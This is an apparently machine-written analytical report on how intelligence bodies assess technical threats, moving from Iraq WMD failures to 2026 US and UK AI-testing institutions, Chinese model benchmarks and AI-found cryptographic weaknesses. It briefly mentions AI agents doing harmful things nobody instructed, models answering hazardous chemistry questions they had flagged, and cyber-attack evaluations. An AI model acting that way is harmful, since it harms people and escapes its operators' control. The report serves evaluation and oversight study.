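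The Iraq Survey Group's findings on the nuclear programme suggest that Vogel was right about where to look. After 1991 many of Iraq's nuclear scientists moved to other work or left the country, and the skills of those who remained declined. Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme, told investigators that making a rotor from an 81-millimetre tube was possible but impractical. An analyst with only the tube and a table of centrifuge dimensions would not have learned this.

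However, know-how is hard to observe from abroad, and an analyst who assumes that a rival lacks it can badly underestimate the rival's capability. American agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, as they had the Soviet Union's before 1949. Answering Vogel's questions also requires people who know how a laboratory in Baghdad recruits, pays and frightens its staff, and others who have run a fermenter. Technical units seldom employ either.

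### The British report that the experts could not see

British assessments of the tubes were more cautious. The Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in March 2002 that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. Its staff had consulted the Ministry of Defence's Defence Intelligence Staff and an outside nuclear expert. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review after its chairman, praised this work. It criticised the dossier that the government published on 24 September 2002 for omitting the substantial re-engineering that the tubes would have needed.

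The most serious British dispute was over chemical weapons. Brian Jones ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He was on leave while officials drafted the dossier. When he returned on 18 September, six days before publication, he found that his staff objected to parts of it. The next day he wrote to his managers that his branch had not seen intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agent since 1998, though he thought it probably had.

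Brian Jones's managers answered that another report justified the wording. MI6 had issued it on 11 September from a new source who said that Iraq had sped up production and was building more facilities. To protect the source, MI6 showed the report to very few people. It did not show it to Jones and his staff, who were among the few people in British intelligence able to judge it as a whole. The head of MI6 told the Prime Minister about the source on 12 September and warned that he was unproven. MI6 withdrew his reports as unreliable in July 2003.

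The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that managers in MI6 and the Defence Intelligence Staff should have arranged for the specialists to see the report instead of judging it themselves. It thought this failure had made a claim in the dossier stronger than the evidence justified. At that time neither the Chief of Defence Intelligence nor his deputy was an intelligence specialist. Access to the report was limited to people who could not assess it, which was much the same problem Robert Clark had complained of at the CIA in the 1970s.

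Brian Jones objected to the certainty of the dossier's claims, but he did not conclude that Iraq had stopped production. In February 2004, after he testified to a public inquiry, The Independent's *Intelligence chief's bombshell* reported his view that no defence intelligence expert had supported the dossier's most contentious claims. The evidence for this is largely his own account, but the Committee agreed with him on the wording about chemical weapons. It also found that the dossier should have explained which weapons it meant when it claimed that Iraq could deploy some within 45 minutes.

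His branch was a separate unit with its own head and experts, but it could reach the people who approved the text only through managers who had already accepted it. A specialist on the drafting team might have known earlier that something was missing, though MI6 could have kept the report from that specialist too.

### What the inquiries proposed

Three inquiries reported within nine months. The American Senate's intelligence committee published its findings in July 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to the tubes being for rockets. Its report, mainly a list of failures, faulted the agencies for not using "red teams", groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view, and the CIA for keeping information from other agencies. Fixing both failings would require analysts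 to compete more and to share more.

Butler's committee reported five days later and mostly favoured integration. It decided against taking the Defence Intelligence Staff out of the Ministry of Defence, because the armed forces depended on the Staff for planning, but wanted it to work more closely with the other agencies. The committee also considered gathering all the government's weapons specialists in one place, as Britain had done for terrorism, but rejected the idea because terrorism analysts deal with daily threats, while weapons programmes develop over years. Allen's rule for engineers would have led to the same conclusion. The committee instead proposed a "virtual" network through which specialists could find and consult one another while staying in their own departments.

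Some of Butler's other proposals were meant to give specialists more independence or standing. One would let analysts in the Defence Intelligence Staff take a dissent to a confidential counsellor outside their chain of command. Under another, the deputy head of the Staff would normally be an intelligence specialist. The committee also suggested appointing a distinguished scientist as part-time adviser to the Cabinet Office, and named Lord Cherwell, R. V. Jones's former patron, as a precedent. The Prime Minister accepted the review's conclusions on the day it appeared, according to the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

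Brian Jones objected in *The JIC presented a well-defined picture to underpin war* that the reformers wanted scientists "on tap if we have to, but not too close to the top", with none on the Joint Intelligence Committee. His objection has some force, since senior officials settled the matter in 2002 without the specialists. But a single scientist on the committee would have needed expertise in biological weapons, rockets and centrifuges, and would still have needed permission to see the report.

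The Silberman-Robb commission delivered its report on 31 March 2005. In a covering letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, the members told the President that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. To combine competition with integration, they proposed a "mission manager" for each major subject, who would direct collection and analysis across all the agencies, encourage rival analyses and make sure that decision-makers saw every agency's view. They also proposed a small centre to coordinate work on the spread of weapons and a unit for long-term research, separate from the daily demand for news.

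The agencies already had competing units, so more competition would not have settled the argument over the tubes. WINPAC and the Energy Department had written opposing papers for more than a year, and each round made them more certain. They lacked an arbiter with the authority and technical knowledge to decide between them, such as the independent committee that the agencies had brought into the SS-8 dispute in the 1960s. A mission manager might have done this if he had chosen to compare the tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration. Butler's network would have helped by getting the Energy Department's paper on the Nasser rocket to the Army analysts who said they had never received it.

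The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement, so it did not treat greater independence from policy-makers as the main remedy. The Energy Department analyst's remark about not wanting to contradict the case for war suggests that analysts can feel pressure without being given an order. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts had accepted that the tubes were probably for rockets, but the CIA had still not published a correction.

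## Who assesses AI capabilities, 2015 to December 2026

The Silberman-Robb commission had wanted one manager for each major subject, in charge of both collection and analysis. In 2015 John Brennan, the CIA's Director, reorganised the agency along similar lines by creating ten mission centres. Six covered regions of the world, and four covered subjects such as terrorism and the spread of weapons, which had been WINPAC's field. Each centre put analysts under the same head as the officers who recruit and run agents. Until then, most analysts and most of these officers had worked in separate directorates.

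The directorates survived, but their main job became hiring and training officers for the centres. An analyst of foreign missiles therefore had one chief for daily tasks and another for his profession, much like an engineer in a matrix organisation. Katz and Allen had found that such engineers pay close attention to who controls their pay and promotion. The CIA does not publish how the centres and directorates divide that control, or how many people work in each centre.

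In October 2021 CIA Director William Burns added a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which covers new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. He opened a China centre at the same time, so a Chinese AI company falls within the remit of both. Both centres are designed to have technical specialists work beside collectors and regional experts. Almost nothing about their assessments of foreign AI is public.

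In 2026 the CIA reorganised again, turning its digital directorate, which Brennan had also created, into a Directorate of Mission Systems that runs cybersecurity and data services, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The directorate lost responsibility for open-source intelligence, meaning published material, which provides much of the evidence on foreign AI.

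### The bodies that write national assessments

The National Intelligence Council, which answers to the Director of National Intelligence, still produces National Intelligence Estimates. In October 2026 President Trump put the Director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to the announcement reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force will coordinate the federal government's effort to keep America ahead in AI. The force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

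The Director, who runs the whole process of producing the estimates, therefore also has a policy to promote in the same field. The Air Force had a similar double interest during the missile gap, but the other agencies did not share it and could dissent.

In Britain, analysts in the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation draft the main national assessments, and the Joint Intelligence Committee still approves them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the codebreaking agency GCHQ, also writes its own assessments of cyber threats and publishes some of them. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. The NCSC's specialists are a separate technical unit inside a collecting agency, which is close to what R. V. Jones asked for in 1945.

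### The NSA becomes a tester

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, set up an AI Security Center in 2023. Tahira Mammen, a mathematician who had spent most of her career at the agency, founded the center and led it for two years, according to her RAND profile, *Tahira Nisa Mammen*. At first the center mostly helped companies and the armed forces protect AI systems from theft and tampering. In October 2024 President Biden also told the center to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks.

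The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, and several government bodies changed their names as a result. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new names are not evidence of how capable a system is.

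An earlier order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the NSA a much larger part in judging American models. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They design the test together, much as a coordinating committee would, but the Director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.

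The companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Shortly after the White House finished the detailed rules, it told developers that the programme would exclude models whose weights anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not confirm that any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

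OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model to the programme for review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the rules remain confidential and that neither the companies nor the government have to publish results or disclose who took part. Outsiders cannot tell what the threshold is, which models have crossed it, or whether a company has ever changed a release because of it.

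The NSA is also copying the CIA's structure. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* a plan for five mission centres, to begin in October. ExecutiveBiz gives January 2027 as the date for full operation. The AI specialists who now form a security unit may or may not join a centre that also collects intelligence on foreign AI. The choice matters because a unit that only defends American systems has less reason to study what Chinese ones can do.

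### Two institutes that test models themselves

Britain and the United States also have units outside their intelligence agencies that run their own AI evaluations. The British unit began in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff are mostly researchers and engineers, many of them from AI companies and universities. They give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets.

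The government created the institute without legislation, and companies give it unreleased models by agreement. It has close ties to the intelligence world for a body in a science department. The head of GCHQ sat on the original taskforce's advisory board. When the institute changed its name, the government announced that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the NCSC, and form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. The institute is a separate technical unit, and partnerships and shared projects link it to the people who write assessments.

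The American institute opened as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards on subjects ranging from encryption to fire safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a broader job, which included comparing American models with those of rivals and leading the government's unclassified tests for national security risks. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

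CAISI's access to unreleased models also depends on voluntary agreements, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes as focused on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and CPO Magazine lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had them before the June 2026 order. CAISI also helps to evaluate AI tools that the government is considering buying, under an arrangement with the General Services Administration recorded by NIST.

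The centre builds some of its tests with companies. With Scale AI it produced DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

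The centre's position has weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

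Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that closeness to the President might bring the centre more attention and money. Before 2026 a finding by CAISI passed through the managers of a standards agency, who had little stake in whether a particular AI model looked dangerous. That protection is weaker if staff answer directly to the officials who make AI policy, although the staff may find it easier to get a warning read.

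### From a test result to an estimate

If the NSA's testers find that a new model can break into well-defended networks without human help, the result is classified, and the Director of the NSA may use it to designate the model. The NSA is one of the agencies that agree the text of a National Intelligence Estimate, so its analysts can write the finding into their contribution and its representative can defend it in the meetings. The June order does not require any of this. It provides for sharing results with AI developers and researchers but does not mention the Director of National Intelligence or the National Intelligence Council.

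If CAISI makes the same discovery, the route is longer. CAISI has no seat at the meetings because its parent, the Commerce Department, is not a member of the intelligence community. Another agency, most likely the NSA or the Energy Department, has to include CAISI's result in its own contribution. In November 2024 the government set up a task force to connect these bodies, chaired by the institute, with members from the NSA, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. The task force was much like the coordinating committees for atomic energy and missiles, but unlike the atomic energy committee in its early years, it had no authority to draft a national estimate.

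In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA's centre and CISA also jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent does something harmful that nobody told it to do (NSA, 2026). Companies should report such incidents and near misses to both CAISSI and the NSA's centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If companies comply, the civilian and intelligence testers will at least start from the same reports. The Office of Scientific Intelligence spent much of its early life trying to get this kind of shared reporting from the armed services.

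In Britain the AI Security Institute can pass results to the Joint Intelligence Organisation or to the NCSC, which combines published research with secret reports in its own assessments. Neither government publishes how many of its testers are on loan from intelligence agencies, or whether any particular test result has changed a national estimate. Outsiders cannot see most of the last stage, in which generalists would have to decide what a score means for a rival's plans.

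### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's published work on Chinese models is the best public evidence of what a separate testing unit can do. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models, so CAISI can download and run them. American analysts of the SS-8, by contrast, could not see how big the missile was until it appeared in a parade.

CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025, under a White House plan that called for federal evaluation of foreign AI. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

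The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and NIST published its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* on 12 December. The figures below are the percentages of tasks each model solved on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 (US) | Opus 4 (US) | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
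| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. The scores support this for hacking and software, but are more mixed elsewhere. Kimi beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests, and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of them. The headline omits these exceptions, but CAISI published the scores, which is some evidence that its analysts were not shaping results to please a department that promotes American technology.

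The evaluation covered more than capability. CAISI found that Kimi had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of these positions in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These findings matter to a company choosing a model, but they do not measure what a rival could do with it.

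CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it trailed the American frontier by eight months. The results appeared on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the estimate and compares costs with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more across the seven. Policy-makers can use a gap in months more easily than a list of percentages, but the estimate covers only released models, and companies in both countries may be holding back stronger ones.

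The British and American institutes also jointly assessed a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The American Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a real attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, twenty independent attempts have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the average made the result look less alarming than the one completed attack did.

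These results show how the downloaded model performed when testers ran it. A Chinese military laboratory could train the same model further on secret data, and CAISI would have no copy of that version. Finding out that such a version exists, or judging how China intends to use it, would require the human sources, intercepts and published papers that intelligence agencies rely on.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

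In November and December 2026 the evidence came from the AI companies, whose models had found new mathematics with consequences for encryption. Governments had to judge how serious these findings were. Two sets of discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

Anthropic published one set of results on 30 November. It concerned lattice problems, a family of mathematical puzzles on which NIST had based its new "post-quantum" standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are meant to withstand the quantum computers that engineers hope to build, which would break the older methods now in use. Anthropic's model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's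 *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several outside cryptographers during November, and with the American government. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes what followed. Rumours of a catastrophic break reached the press on 26 November. The cryptographers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, issued their assessment on the evening that Anthropic published. They found that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks on the two standards, and advised everyone to continue moving to those standards.

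Three days later, NIST (2026) reached the same conclusion as Anthropic and the outside panel. It had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. The NSA's guidance of 2 December left the lattice standards unchanged, which implies the same view, though the agency published no separate analysis. The papers are public, so anyone with the training can check these conclusions. The panel was able to respond on the evening of 30 November largely because it had seen the mathematics in advance.

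The other set of discoveries remains secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement published by the NSA that American AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the algorithms. The agencies judged, "in consultation with these technology companies", that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to Mowshowitz, unpublished findings by both Anthropic and OpenAI had prompted the warnings.

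The NSA gave readers two messages on the same day. In its own news release, it called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, and it told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once. The two messages are compatible, because a weakness may be harmless this year and dangerous in three. But neither document gave a date, and a company deciding whether to spend money in December needed to know how long it had.

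People outside government therefore tried to deduce the secret from the instructions. The NSA had told network owners to find and remove several methods not approved for such networks. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), some of these protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies, and the guidance allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary substitute. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred that an ordinary computer might now be able to attack the popular 256-bit elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected this and other interpretations. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can fall well short of a usable attack. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

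On 3 December, according to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. This may have been the most informative public sign. Google, which was also among the companies that endorsed the government's guidance, may have acted on a private briefing or on the same clues the public had, so its decision is only suggestive.

NIST had the weakest public role, although it writes the civilian standards that most of the world uses. Its statement addressed the research that Anthropic had reported but not the private disclosures. It promised to retire the older methods sooner but gave no revised dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. NIST may have known more than it could publish. If it did not, the government's civilian specialists on these algorithms were in the same position as Brian Jones's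 staff in 2002, who were asked to endorse a judgement without having seen the evidence for it.

The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness that only it knew about would have been valuable to it. Soghoian asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses, and acknowledged that only people with access to classified information could answer. He understood that the experts who had seen the findings were sworn to secrecy, and that academic cryptographers had said little about them. An outside panel might have settled some of these doubts, as one did for the lattice papers, but none had published an opinion on the secret discoveries by 5 December.

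The government has not disclosed when the companies first told it of the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies needed days or months to judge the discoveries that affect encryption now in use. Outside reviewers took a few weeks at most to assess the lattice findings, from a private briefing in November to a published verdict on the 30th.

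## Which arguments carry over to AI, 2023 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that it claimed could beat one of OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. It also claimed to have spent far less on R1 than American companies spent on their models. Senior officials in the outgoing and incoming American administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American AI developers.

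*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that analysts could have anticipated DeepSeek's rise. Chinese media had published detailed profiles of the company since 2023, and its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers computing vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. The private research firm SemiAnalysis had also already written about DeepSeek. The writer admitted the benefit of hindsight, and similar clues would have fitted many Chinese start-ups that failed.

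### A new centre, or specialists in every team

The same writer wanted to turn a new office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would write its own assessments, plan collection and deal with companies for all the agencies. Willard Machle wanted a similar combination of powers for the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence in 1949.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for a dedicated institution in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Philip Zelikow had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and one of his co-authors was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They were less worried about the products that companies sell than about what a hostile state could build with its own data and methods. They argued that companies have no commercial reason to study such models, lack the secret intelligence to do it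 well, and should not "grade their own homework". They therefore wanted each government to name one or more lead institutions that could work inside and outside the companies.

Zelikow and his colleagues were reluctant to take AI testing away from the civilian institutes in Britain and the United States. They also wanted to limit the testers' role, because they thought the people who measure a danger are not the right people to weigh it against a technology's benefits. This is close to William Donovan's view in 1950 that researchers should not audit their own findings, though Zelikow and his colleagues would leave the weighing to elected governments instead of a board of estimators.

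Other supporters of a dedicated office emphasize that it could anticipate problems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argued that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing could have predicted the industry's electricity shortage years earlier.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, drafted the most detailed plan. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed an analytical cell in the Pentagon to follow China's progress towards advanced AI. The cell would employ experts on the Chinese military, AI engineers and intelligence analysts, and would write a classified assessment at least once a year. For the Pentagon's wider work on advanced AI, at least half the technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience, and staff could spend 90 days or more in leading AI laboratories.

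Harrigan's cell would bring together the mixture of people that Lloyd Jordan wanted in the 1970s, but its other duties are a problem, because it would also judge whether American technology controls were working, recommend changes to them and propose countermeasures. It would sit under the official who promotes the Pentagon's own use of AI, and who would have a stake in how threatening China's AI looked. The cell would also have to "coordinate" with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to see their reports. OSI waited eight weeks for photographs under that kind of arrangement with the armed services.

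Other proposals would keep the existing drafters. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President* (2025) proposes that the National Intelligence Council and the small technology office write regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign technology. A council of outside experts would advise the agencies. The National Intelligence Council would also keep a library of the best unclassified studies, because private researchers were ahead of the agencies on subjects such as Chinese chip production. The plan combines generalist drafters, a small separate office and outside advisers.

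Four of these proposals probably reflect the thinking of one circle of people, so the agreement among the proposals is less impressive than it looks. Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, and he had chaired the national AI commission (NSCAI), whose *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* called for faster collection of scientific and technical intelligence. The Cipher Brief's writer repeated several of the Project's recommendations almost word for word.

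The Trump administration has come closest to spreading expertise through existing teams. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collection and analysis on foreign AI, from chips to government policy, but created no unit for it. It also ordered special pay for technical recruits, a reserve of experts outside government and a training course to keep existing staff informed about the most advanced models. In October, Trump gave the new Super Intelligence Force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

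Congress has done less for AI than for biotechnology. The intelligence law of December 2025 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025) provides for senior officials responsible for biotechnology and for more biotechnology talent in the agencies. Its AI provisions mostly concern the agencies' own use of AI, and include a ban on DeepSeek on their systems. For the Pentagon, legislators chose a committee of senior leaders to study advanced AI, which DefenseScoop describes in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. Senators are also closing offices, which is an obstacle to creating a new intelligence centre. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes provisions that would repeal the laws behind the agencies' innovation unit, their chief data officer and two councils.

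These plans rest on worries about China and on the companies' lead in expertise. The comparisons with Jones, OSI and Iraq in the rest of this section are this report's own inferences and are not taken from the plans' supporters.

### What is different about AI

Allen's rule was to keep engineers in their specialist department when their field moves fast and the assignment is long. AI is an extreme case of a fast-moving field. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. A specialist who had left a testing team eight months before that assessment to join a team of China analysts would never have worked with an American model much better than V4 Pro.

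That seems to favour a separate unit, but Allen assumed that the department held up-to-date knowledge of the field. In AI the companies' laboratories hold it, and a government unit can fall behind them even if its specialists work together. Harrigan's rotations address this, though what people learn in 90 days will also go out of date quickly.

Some things about AI change more slowly. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and what a benchmark can measure has not changed much. Specialists in chip manufacturing or electricity supply could sit with a regional team for a long time without their knowledge going out of date, and a training course could teach generalists to ask which version of a model was tested. The people who run and test the newest models need a specialist unit most.

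Specialists are also scarce, as they were in 1949, when OSI lowered its standards to fill its posts. Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect of governments matching the AI companies' money and staff. Jones thought scarcity was a reason to have one scientific staff instead of three. The United States already has testers at CAISI and the NSA, and Harrigan's proposed cell would recruit from the same small pool.

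The AI specialists whom governments want often work for the companies whose models they would assess, whereas the scientists whom OSI could not hire mostly worked for universities or on American weapons. A biologist who took one of the two-year posts that the Intelligence Science Board proposed in 2004 could have returned to a university laboratory with little at stake in the agencies' judgments about Iraq. An engineer on leave from an AI company would return to a business that competes with the developers of the Chinese models he had rated.

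Hiring such people permanently does not remove the difficulty, because a unit that recruits from the industry can be drawn into the government's disputes with particular companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead the centre, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

One large advantage of AI for assessors is that anyone with enough computers can test a released Chinese model. If two groups get different scores, they can compare their methods and run the test again. That weakens the case for an arbiter between rival units, at least on what a released model can do. Testers also share equipment and test suites, which strengthens the case for putting them together.

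Secrecy removes much of this advantage, because outsiders cannot repeat a test they know nothing about. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the President's new order on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the new process gave no role to Congress's auditors and required no unclassified summary. She accepted that a secret test stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. That is a stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide every result.

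An unreleased foreign model is more like a Soviet missile, because analysts have to infer what it can do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models whose developers had removed the safeguards. CAISI's staff therefore have some idea how far American companies' private models are ahead of their public ones. Assuming the same gap in China would risk repeating the mistake of the nuclear analysts of 1949, who made a similar assumption about Soviet engineers.

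Zelikow and colleagues suggested a better method, in which government scientists could build dangerous models themselves, under strict security, partly to learn what signs such work leaves. Collectors could then look for those signs. Albert Wheelon wanted analysts and collectors to work together in this way on Soviet missile tests. This is an argument for putting testers close to collectors, but CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, has no collectors.

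### From a score to what someone can do

Kathleen Vogel criticized the Iraq analysts for studying equipment and neglecting the skills of the people using it. Her criticism applies unevenly to AI, because a model that can break into a network unaided supplies much of the skill itself. A small criminal group that obtains such a model may soon be able to do what the testers saw it do. Judging the threat then depends on questions that engineers cannot answer alone, such as what the model costs to run, whether its developer can shut out criminal customers, and which groups would want it.

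In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest, has the right military data and connects them to command systems. He wrote that this takes armed forces years. Test scores show little about this process, so specialists on China's military matter at least as much as engineers for assessing its military use of AI.

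Risk assessors also need decision-makers to listen to them, and the recent record is discouraging. CAISI's staff appear to have done testing days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but Transformer found that their results seemed to have little influence. The decision came out of a dispute among senior officials and business leaders close to the President. No one in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

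The British institute appears to have more influence, and much of it comes from its leaders' ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in 2025. R. V. Jones's influence similarly depended on Frederick Lindemann's friendship with Churchill, and it did not outlast his friends' time in office. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department. A move might bring it closer to secret evidence, but it would also put it under a new superior responsible for buying weapons or negotiating treaties.

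### Laboratory scientists as sources

Jones held that weapon designers are valuable sources but poor judges of the enemy's weapons, and in most respects this applies to AI companies' scientists. They know which of their own experiments failed, and almost nobody else does. But DeepSeek surprised many of them, while a research firm that built no models had taken it seriously. Zelikow and colleagues noted that when technology speeds up, those most surprised are often "the pioneers at the frontier".

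Jones's most dangerous case was a weapon that only the enemy had managed to build. The nearest equivalent in AI is a training method that American researchers have tried and abandoned. If a Chinese laboratory made the method work, the best-qualified Americans might sincerely say that it could not work, while someone who had never tried it could be easier to persuade that it worked.

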